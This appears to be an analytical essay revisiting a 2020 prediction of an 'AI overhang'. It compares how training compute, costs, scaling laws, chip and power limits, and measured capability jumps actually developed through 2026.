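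In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. But a funder persuaded by Jones would have added new money instead of dividing the existing pool. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the danger once it arrives, depending on the size of the market.

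None of this accounts for a government acting on a warning. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, all of which a government could encourage. If a public warning reveals both teams' capabilities but also leads governments to halve the enmity between them, the risk falls from 33 to 23 per cent, so the warning does more good than harm. If the warning also attracts a third team, the risk is 32 per cent, so almost all of the benefit is lost.

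## How training compute and spending grew after GPT-3

In the race models, every competitor starts at once, but the race Jones expected took years to begin. In July 2020 he predicted that projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 would follow within months. The first known model with 100 times GPT-3's training compute appeared in December 2023, and a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute followed in February 2025.

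### The largest known runs

OpenAI kept the size of GPT-4 secret, and many of its rivals have since done the same with their own models, so outsiders have to estimate how much compute these models took to train. The most complete estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute with a database of thousands of AI models. If a developer reports a model's parameters and training tokens, Epoch calculates the number of operations from them, much as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3. Otherwise it uses the number of chips and the length of the run or, if those aren't available, the model's test scores. The table lists some of the largest runs and how long after Jones's post each model appeared.

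| Model | Developer | Published | Months after the post | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | – | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | October 2021 | 15 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 17 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | December 2021 | 17 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.2 |
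| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 21 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 32 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 41 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 55 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1,100 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 60 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,600 |

The database also lists Google's FLAN, from September 2021, at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6.4 times GPT-3's training compute. That figure is probably too high, because Google made FLAN by further training a 137-billion-parameter model from its LaMDA project, and the database lists LaMDA itself at only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

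Many other entries are rough. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a margin of error of a factor of 3 for the most reliable records, 10 for the next group and 30 for the speculative ones. GPT-4 may therefore have been the first model trained with at least 100 times GPT-3's compute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI put Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. It has since lowered its estimate for Grok 3 and more than tripled its estimate for GPT-4.5, to 2.1 × 10^26. Both estimates for Grok 3 are more than 1,000 times GPT-3's compute.

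Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but by late 2026 somebody had probably done a larger one without publishing its size. Training Grok 4 took about 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which researchers now use as a unit of computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, enough in principle to repeat Grok 4's training in a week.

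### Years rather than months

The same page reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, the time in years to reach a multiple m is:

t = ln m / ln 5

At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases 100-fold in 2.9 years and 1,000-fold in 4.3. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives 2.6 to 3.3 years for a 100-fold increase and 3.9 to 5 years for a 1,000-fold increase. Jones thought "months" could mean 18 months at most. To increase compute 100-fold in that time, developers would have had to increase it more than 21-fold a year.

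The known models took even longer than the trend implies, passing 100 times GPT-3's training compute after 3.5 years and 1,000 times after 4.7 years. Growth was slow at first, with compute rising eightfold in the 22 months from GPT-3 to PaLM, and then another eightfold in the 11 months from PaLM to GPT-4.

Epoch AI also gives an increase in training compute of about 10,000-fold since 2020, although Grok 4 used only 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. The larger figure is the rise in a trend line through the models that ranked among the five largest when they came out. That line starts well below GPT-3, which used far more compute than most models of its time. Facebook's RoBERTa Large, from July 2019, used 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thirty-seventh of GPT-3's compute. If the line ends near Grok 4, it must begin at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute. The dates fit this reading, because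 a 10,000-fold rise at fivefold growth a year takes 5.7 years, from January 2020 to about September 2025.

### Jones's review after nine months

In spring 2021, a reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked Jones whether he had changed his mind, since nobody had announced a training run using close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Google had published the Switch Transformer, which had up to 1.6 trillion parameters, but each token passes through only a small part of that network, so the extra parameters needed little extra compute.

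By then, Jones found his post "shrill". He agreed that reality had "substantially undershot my fears" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. The people with the budgets had been harder to convince than he expected, but he still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model 10 times larger within 18 months.

That did not quite happen. The 18 months from his original post ended in January 2022, when the largest reliable figure was 3.2 times GPT-3's compute, for Baidu's model. The 18 months from his review ended in October 2022. By then Google had published PaLM, at 8 times, and Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematics, at 8.6 times. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4, with about 67 times GPT-3's compute, by August 2022, but did not announce it until March 2023. Estimates of the overhang based on published models were therefore at least seven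 months out of date.

### What the runs cost

Jones had thought a company might spend $1 billion or more on a 100-fold model, but the actual training runs cost much less. GPT-4 cost about $40 million and Gemini 1.0 Ultra about $30 million, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's life that each run used up.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. It reached this figure by two methods. One multiplied the H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour, and the other added the chips' loss of value during the run to the cost of power. Both methods depend on xAI's public statements about the run, which were often vague. At $490 million, a petaflop/s-day cost about $85, between Jones's two prices of $25 and $1,000. At his higher price, Grok 4 would have cost $5.8 billion. Part of the saving came from waiting five years for better chips.

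Costs have still risen quickly. The institute estimated in 2025 that the cost of training the largest models was growing 2.4-fold a year, and its November 2026 page gives 3.5-fold. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the same database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date. As of July 2026, the highest cost had risen about tenfold since GPT-4 but was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. No run in the public record has yet cost the $1 billion that Jones thought a company might spend in 2020.

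These figures cover only the final training run, not salaries, failed attempts or the smaller experiments that developers use to choose a design. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

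Jones wrote about projects, so a budget that includes the experiments is arguably a fairer comparison. On that basis, companies passed $1 billion some time ago. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026), and about half of its compute that year went to research and training. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for all purposes rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*).

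### The new scaling recipe

The technical limits on Jones's list do not explain the slow start. PaLM, the largest known model of the first two years, would have cost $29 million even at $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, and its training used fewer chips than GPT-3's. Companies had not yet tried to build a model large enough to run into those limits.

In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, revised the 2020 scaling law. The team trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that as compute (C) grows, developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, each roughly as C^0.5. Under the 2020 law, parameters grew as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.26. The new rule works out at about 20 tokens per parameter.

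Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and measured performance partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, which distorted the comparison between using a larger model and training on more text.

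To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent to Gopher's 60.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens:

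loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The other terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little text. The table applies the formula to GPT-3 and to models with about 1,000 times its compute under each recipe. These losses are not comparable with those from the 2020 formulas, because the text is different.

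| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 1,000-fold, 2020 recipe | 27 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| 1,000-fold, 2022 recipe | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.79 |

About four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from a shortage of training text. Spending 1,000 times as much would have removed about half of the avoidable loss under the old recipe and more than two-thirds under the new one. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the published constants were inaccurate. Its own constants narrow the gap between the recipes but still support using about 20 tokens per parameter.

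Nostalgebraist was therefore right that developers needed to devote more of their compute to data. The commenter who feared that a company would gain little from spending $1 billion was right only about companies that kept to the 2020 recipe.

The revision also ended the growth in parameters that many people had expected. One reader of Jones's post had extrapolated to models of 100 trillion parameters within two to four years. Branwen predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written for GPT-3's second anniversary in 2022, that no model using all its parameters on every token would exceed PaLM's 540 billion.

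### Whether the text ran out

Jones estimated that a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need 10 trillion tokens, which was too low. He was right to scale tokens with the square root of compute, but he started from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. Under the new rule, a model with GPT-3's compute should have had about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, so one with 1,000 times the compute would need about 32 trillion tokens.

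He was right that developers could find enough text for the next few years. Meta's Llama 3.1, published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, that implies 15.6 trillion training tokens. That is 38 times the 410 billion tokens that nostalgebraist had thought were practically all the text available. It is also more than the 11 trillion tokens the new rule recommends for that much compute.

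The supply of training text may become a tighter limit later. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the second half of 2025, lists improving synthetic data (text that models generate for training) among the problems companies were working on for runs beyond 10^27 FLOP, about 3,200 times GPT-3's training compute.

### Networks and chips

Jones worried about the step from connecting 500 V100s to connecting 500,000. But engineers had already gone well beyond 500. The database lists 10,000 chips for GPT-3, which could have done the run's 405 chip-years of work in about 15 days. For Grok 4 it lists 200,000 chips. If they were all H100s and ran throughout, they would have finished in about 51 days, each doing some 23 times as many operations a second as GPT-3's V100s. The growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 then breaks down as follows:

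20 (more chips) × 3.5 (longer run) × 23 (faster chips) ≈ 1,600

Developers therefore reached a 1,600-fold increase with less than half as many chips as Jones had imagined for a 1,000-fold increase. Networking has not held them back much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, fast enough for the compute used in the largest training runs to grow four to five times a year.

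Developers cannot lengthen training runs indefinitely. If a run lasts too long, its chips and methods become outdated, and the developer would have done better to start later. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months. Training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

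Chip supply slowed scaling the most, though later than Jones had expected. In 2022 Branwen described a continuing shortage in which many researchers had never got hold of an A100, Nvidia's successor to the V100. The largest companies could get them, and Microsoft and Nvidia used 4,480 for Megatron-Turing. After demand jumped in 2023, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in a year. Jones had thought chipmakers would struggle to expand production within months, and even this growth took longer.

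By 2025 chips were a limit even for OpenAI. The Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 graphics chips and probably more, while OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of that year. Such a run could have used half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and users. Most companies would also have had to split the run between data centres in different places, which is less efficient. Josh You did not expect a run of that size before 2027.

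GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the initial training on text. GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, and OpenAI could get comparable gains with much less compute by training an existing model to reason through problems step by step. The pause in pretraining therefore happened both because chips were scarce and because OpenAI had a better use for them.

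Electricity and buildings have become limits too. Grok 4's training used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, 240 times as much as GPT-3's. That is an average of 250 megawatts over 51 days. The largest new data centres draw a gigawatt or more and take about two years to build, so a company that decides to expand has to wait for the building as well as the chips.

### Running costs and the remaining limits

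Running costs per page have fallen. Under the 2022 recipe, a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute has about nine times its parameters, so Jones's method would put a page at around 2 cents rather than $2. Hardware and software have also improved. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

But low prices attracted so many users that running finished models took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Training needs the same chips, so the cost of running models did slow scaling, through total demand rather than the price of each page.

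The length of text a model could process stopped being a serious limit in February 2024, when Google announced that Gemini 1.5 Pro could handle up to a million tokens, or about seven novels' worth. That took three and a half years, which supports Jones's view that nobody would solve the problem in months. He also worried that competition would eliminate profits, but this has not deterred investors so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, even though freely available models such as DeepSeek's were not far behind in quality.

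### The spending overhang in 2026

Most of the overhang that Jones described is gone. In 2020, a training run 100 times larger than GPT-3's would have cost $364 million at his higher price. A run 100 times larger than Grok 4's would cost about $49 billion at Grok 4's price per operation. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, three times its 2025 budget.

Finding enough chips would be even harder, because a developer would need 24.6 billion H100-hours. At the end of 2025 the world had perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and that one model would have occupied all of them for 64 days.

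Smaller jumps are still possible. The institute's median estimates of the capacity in use at five leading developers in December 2025 were:

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |

Using half of its chips for a single run, OpenAI could have trained a model about four times larger than Grok 4 in 51 days, or about 23 times larger in nine months. The longer run would have left almost nothing for other research. These figures are for the end of 2025, and both the stock of chips and the unpublished runs have probably grown since.

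The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the world total of 16 million. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the world total falls to 12 million and the developers' share rises to about half. Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half of the total. Much of the rest is used by smaller developers and for other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. The leading developers could therefore still grow by taking over capacity from others, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, but the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

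There is also less uncommitted money. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output. Jones had doubted that markets could raise that much for a single model. Investors and companies now commit a similar sum every year, though it is spread across the industry. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can borrow, and a case study of Anthropic that August found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

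How long the leading developers can keep outgrowing the industry depends on how much of its computing capacity they already use. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

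## Whether capabilities rose suddenly

Developers took three and a half years to reach 100 times GPT-3's training compute, so the sudden leap in size that Jones feared did not happen. Abilities could still have risen suddenly, because they also depend on training methods and tools, and because a model that improves steadily may cross a threshold at which it becomes useful for something new.

A jump here means progress well above the earlier trend on a stated measure, and jumps are easiest to compare by how much time they put a model ahead of that trend. A model is seven months ahead if it reaches a score that the trend would have reached seven months later. A 100-fold increase in training compute takes 2.9 years at the pace developers have kept up since 2020, so a company that had done this within six months of GPT-3 would have been more than two years ahead.

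### GPT-3 itself

In late 2021 Christiano and Branwen disagreed about whether GPT-3 had been a jump. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually, and he thought GPT-3 fitted that view much better than it fitted that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected sudden breaks. Someone who agreed with Christiano had charted progress on Penn Treebank, a collection of text long used to test language models. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend on that chart.

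Branwen replied that GPT-3 had shocked nearly everyone who had dismissed simple scaling, because the trend had continued when they expected it to stop. He thought a long trend consists of many S-shaped curves, each of which flattens out unless somebody makes the next discovery. Go programs that relied on tree search alone, for example, had stalled well below the best human players. He also thought Penn Treebank was the wrong measure. He said a model that needed 0.95 bits per character was a toy and one that needed 0.90 was mostly useless, but one that needed 0.80 was useful, and nobody could have predicted this from the numbers. He added that nobody could tell him at what loss a model would be able to break into computers.

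Christiano was willing to predict revenue and benchmark scores, and was sceptical of a view whose proponents offered no measure of their own. Yudkowsky answered that the most important events are milestones, which are hard to define in advance. Another participant pointed out that in Google's tests of a chatbot, human ratings of its answers had risen linearly as it got better at predicting text, so at least some abilities improve in step with text prediction.

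GPT-3 was a jump on Penn Treebank by the definition above, though a smaller one than its reputation suggests. Branwen's separate point about usefulness matters more to anyone hoping for a warning of dangerous abilities.

### Whether lower loss brings general ability

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) was more sceptical. He accepted Branwen's argument that a model that had learned every pattern in text would have most human abilities, and that more compute and data might eventually produce one. But he doubted that the next few tenfold increases would make models noticeably smarter. He thought the abilities people cared about might depend on the last small reductions in loss, where the differences are too small for ordinary tests to detect.

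Nostalgebraist thought that prompting could not establish that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, as enthusiasts claimed, because a larger model may be better at the task or only better at recognising which task the prompt describes. He preferred to train a model on the task directly, much as an experimenter tests whether a mouse can solve a maze by putting food at the end. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did about as well after such training as GPT-3 did from prompts. This meant either that prompting failed to show most of GPT-3's ability or that the extra size had added little.

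He forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and their abstract reasoning would achieve little. He published the draft four months after writing it, and by then he no longer fully endorsed it.

The forecast about reasoning was wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a player explores and solves unfamiliar environments. The software company MindStudio noted that the ARC-AGI-3 score came from a set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models on OpenAI's chart ran under less favourable conditions. That makes the improvement look larger than it was, but not by enough to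 make the forecast right. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

His argument about loss has held up better than his forecast, because developers did not reach these results by text prediction alone. They added reinforcement learning and had the models write out long chains of reasoning. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives some idea of how much these methods contributed. GPT-4 scores 126, and GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much training compute but no such reasoning, scores 138. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months before GPT-4.5, scores 143. Scale therefore did bring a general improvement, contrary to his expectation,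 but reasoning brought a larger one sooner. He also guessed that language models might end up as parts of a larger system, as they have in today's agents.

### Abilities that seem to appear abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. It showed that the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems and that scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The largest version of Google's PaLM also beat chance on the word-sense test, which GPT-3 had not done. GPT-3 may have failed partly because of the prompt Brown and colleagues used for that test, which nostalgebraist had noticed was poorly worded.

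Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates the effect. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the model gets credit only when all ten are right, it passes with probability p^10. The table also shows the same model on a task of 50 steps.

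| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | All ten right | All 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 7.7% |

Accuracy per step rises by less than a fifth from top to bottom, and a score that gives partial credit rises just as gradually. The all-or-nothing score on ten steps rises more than fivefold. On 50 steps, the model seems unable to do the task at all until accuracy per step passes 0.9.

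Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, the sharp rise became a smooth one. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement.

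The reply explains why the rise was abrupt, but the abruptness still matters. A program with one wrong line in ten may not run at all, so its user cares about the all-or-nothing score. In practice, the reply helps with forecasting, because somebody who had measured accuracy per step at 0.80 and 0.85 could have predicted the rise. But that person would also have needed to know which steps a dangerous task involves and how to score each of them, and nobody had worked that out for the abilities on Branwen's list.

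The same arithmetic gives the length of task that a model can finish half the time, in steps:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model must get every step of a task right and its errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about three steps at a per-step accuracy of 0.80, seven at 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete, so small improvements can then add hours to that length.

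### The record in numbers

The table shows how far ahead of the earlier trend some notable models were when they came out.

| Model | Measure | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Predicting text in Penn Treebank | 1–2 years |
| First reasoning models (September 2024) | ECI | 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Exploiting software flaws | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Length of software tasks | 4 months |
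| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | ECI | 2 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | ECI | 5 months |

GPT-4 is missing because too few models before 2023 have reliable ECI scores to establish a trend. It may well have been the largest jump. The versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released in the year after GPT-4 scored between 113 and 118, or 8 to 13 points less than GPT-4. At the rate of progress over the next two years, closing that gap would have taken between 16 months and a little over two years. No other model beat GPT-4 by as much as a point until April 2024. A large jump followed by a year of almost no improvement is roughly what one would expect if an overhang had been used up, although the 90 per cent interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

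The best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. On the day of that release, Epoch AI's new trend line was 4.7 points above its old one. The nine months in the table come from this gap.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On the ECI, a mathematics index and a measure of task length, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models,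 which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Epoch AI suggested that developers had aimed reinforcement learning at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

The date of the change is also uncertain. In another analysis by Epoch AI, the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Reasoning may therefore explain only part of the change.

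In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported an ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. The trend that Epoch AI had fitted to data from 1 September predicted 168 for that week, with a 90 per cent interval of 164.5 to 174.1. The new score was just inside that range, and about one new record in 20 should come out that high by chance. It deserves to be taken more seriously than that because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days, and because the record had risen from 162.5 in June to 174, twice the usual pace. But the record had not moved for most of that summer, so some of the rise was catching up.

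METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. This length has doubled regularly, and a LessWrong commenter who ran a statistical test on METR's data in December 2025 found that the doubling time fell from about eight months to five in 2024. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, at around the same time. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, could complete tasks of about five hours with a 50 per cent success rate. At a five-month doubling time, that length would have reached about nine hours by April 2026, but Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos as 16 hours, about four months ahead of that trend.

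For an 80 per cent success rate, however, the figure was only three hours. If a model failed at a constant rate throughout a task, the formula above would predict about five hours. Anyone who needed reliable work therefore saw a smaller advance than the 16-hour figure suggests. Some commenters also trusted METR's test less than they once had.

### Mythos and software flaws

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding flaws in software and exploiting them. To check this, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because they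 relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

The evidence for a sudden rise in the ability to find flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that would search their own code, so the rise may reflect more searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview mainly saved people time by judging better which flaws mattered. If so, part of the apparent leap was a small overhang,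 since it came from spending money on an ability that already existed.

The same family of models was close to the trend in general ability. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June, scored 162.5 on the ECI against a predicted 162. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes an analysis by Ramez Naam that reached a similar conclusion about Mythos. Naam found that Mythos broke the trend among Anthropic's own models, but only because Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and was now slightly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether this comparison meant much.

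UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, while Mythos Preview could carry out a multi-stage attack on a vulnerable test network without help. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin was unsure how large the advance was, but argued that a straight line on a graph does not rule out huge jumps in practical effect. He also suggested that people had been paying too little attention beforehand, which can make a steady trend feel like a jump.

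### Jumps without larger budgets

Jones expected a larger budget to cause the jump, but some of the clearest jumps since then have come from improving existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, which it made by training the same base model to reason, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI gives them capability scores of 133.1 and 139.7. At the older pace, that 6.6-point gain would have taken about a year, but the two releases were less than a month apart.

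In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen had written that people were using models in "extremely dumb ways" and that having a model reason in writing, or training it on its own best answers, already produced striking gains. He therefore expected abilities to arrive unevenly and suddenly.

For many programmers, the most abrupt change came at the end of 2025. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, dismissed the output of coding agents as slop. By late December, he felt he could be ten times as productive if he learned to combine the tools that had appeared over the past year. Willison (2026) quotes him as later saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

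The ECI shows no such break. Many people credited Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, but it scored 150, three points below the record Google's Gemini 3 Pro had set six days earlier. *November Inflection* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison's explanation that small improvements had tipped the models over an "invisible capability line". This fits the ten-step example, in which raising accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the pass rate from 35 to 60 per cent.

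The LessWrong post *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* (December 2025), which takes its name from Jones's, suggests another explanation, that models already had the ability and users were still learning to draw on it. Its main example is Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, the program through which Claude models read, edit and test code. In 30 days he added 259 sets of changes to his projects, all written by Opus 4.5. Cherny had an obvious incentive to promote the product, and many of the changes may have been small. But he also said that new colleagues often got more out of the model than experienced ones, because they had no memory of what older models could not do.

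This was an overhang in Jones's sense, except that the unused resources were skill, software and working habits instead of money. One commenter got much better results just by asking Claude Code to review its own work. The commenter thought organisations were the larger bottleneck, because they had designed their routines for work without agents and would need a long time to develop new ones. An individual can take advantage of this kind of overhang in an afternoon, but every company has to do so separately, so the effect on the economy should be more gradual than Karpathy's experience suggests.

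Other commenters thought the post exaggerated what was available. One had asked Opus 4.5 to restore a user's session after a lost connection. Its first plan would not have worked, and after the commenter corrected the plan, the model left the crucial change out of the code. The post had asked how superhuman programmers could fail to arrive by the end of 2026, but its author later calculated that, with a five-month doubling time, models would not manage month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability until April 2029. Evidence from the following year supports the slower estimate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

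Whether capabilities rose suddenly therefore depends on the measure. General ability has risen quickly and mostly steadily, with a clear break in the trend in 2024 and probably an earlier one at GPT-4. Since 2024 even the leading models have been only months ahead of the trend, whereas Jones's 100-fold project would have put a model two years or more ahead. Particular skills, such as exploiting software flaws, have improved less evenly, and the sharpest changes have been in what people could use the models for.

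## What set off the large investments

The dates of the investments since 2020 allow a rough test of whether talk of an overhang could have brought the spending forward. The five possible triggers are OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in May 2020, the company's API in the following weeks, the essays by Branwen and Jones that summer, ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023.

### Who noticed GPT-3 in 2020

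OpenAI did little to draw attention to the GPT-3 paper. It held the paper back for some months, and an employee later told the researcher Toby Shevlane that worry about artificial general intelligence was one of the reasons. The staff also wrote the paper to avoid hype. This worked for about six weeks. Until 11 July 2020, Google searches for GPT-3 ran at 1 or 2 per cent of their peak later that month. Then people with access to the API began posting examples on Twitter of the model writing working code, and searches peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July. At the peak of activity on Twitter, users posted about 900 messages mentioning GPT-3 every three hours.

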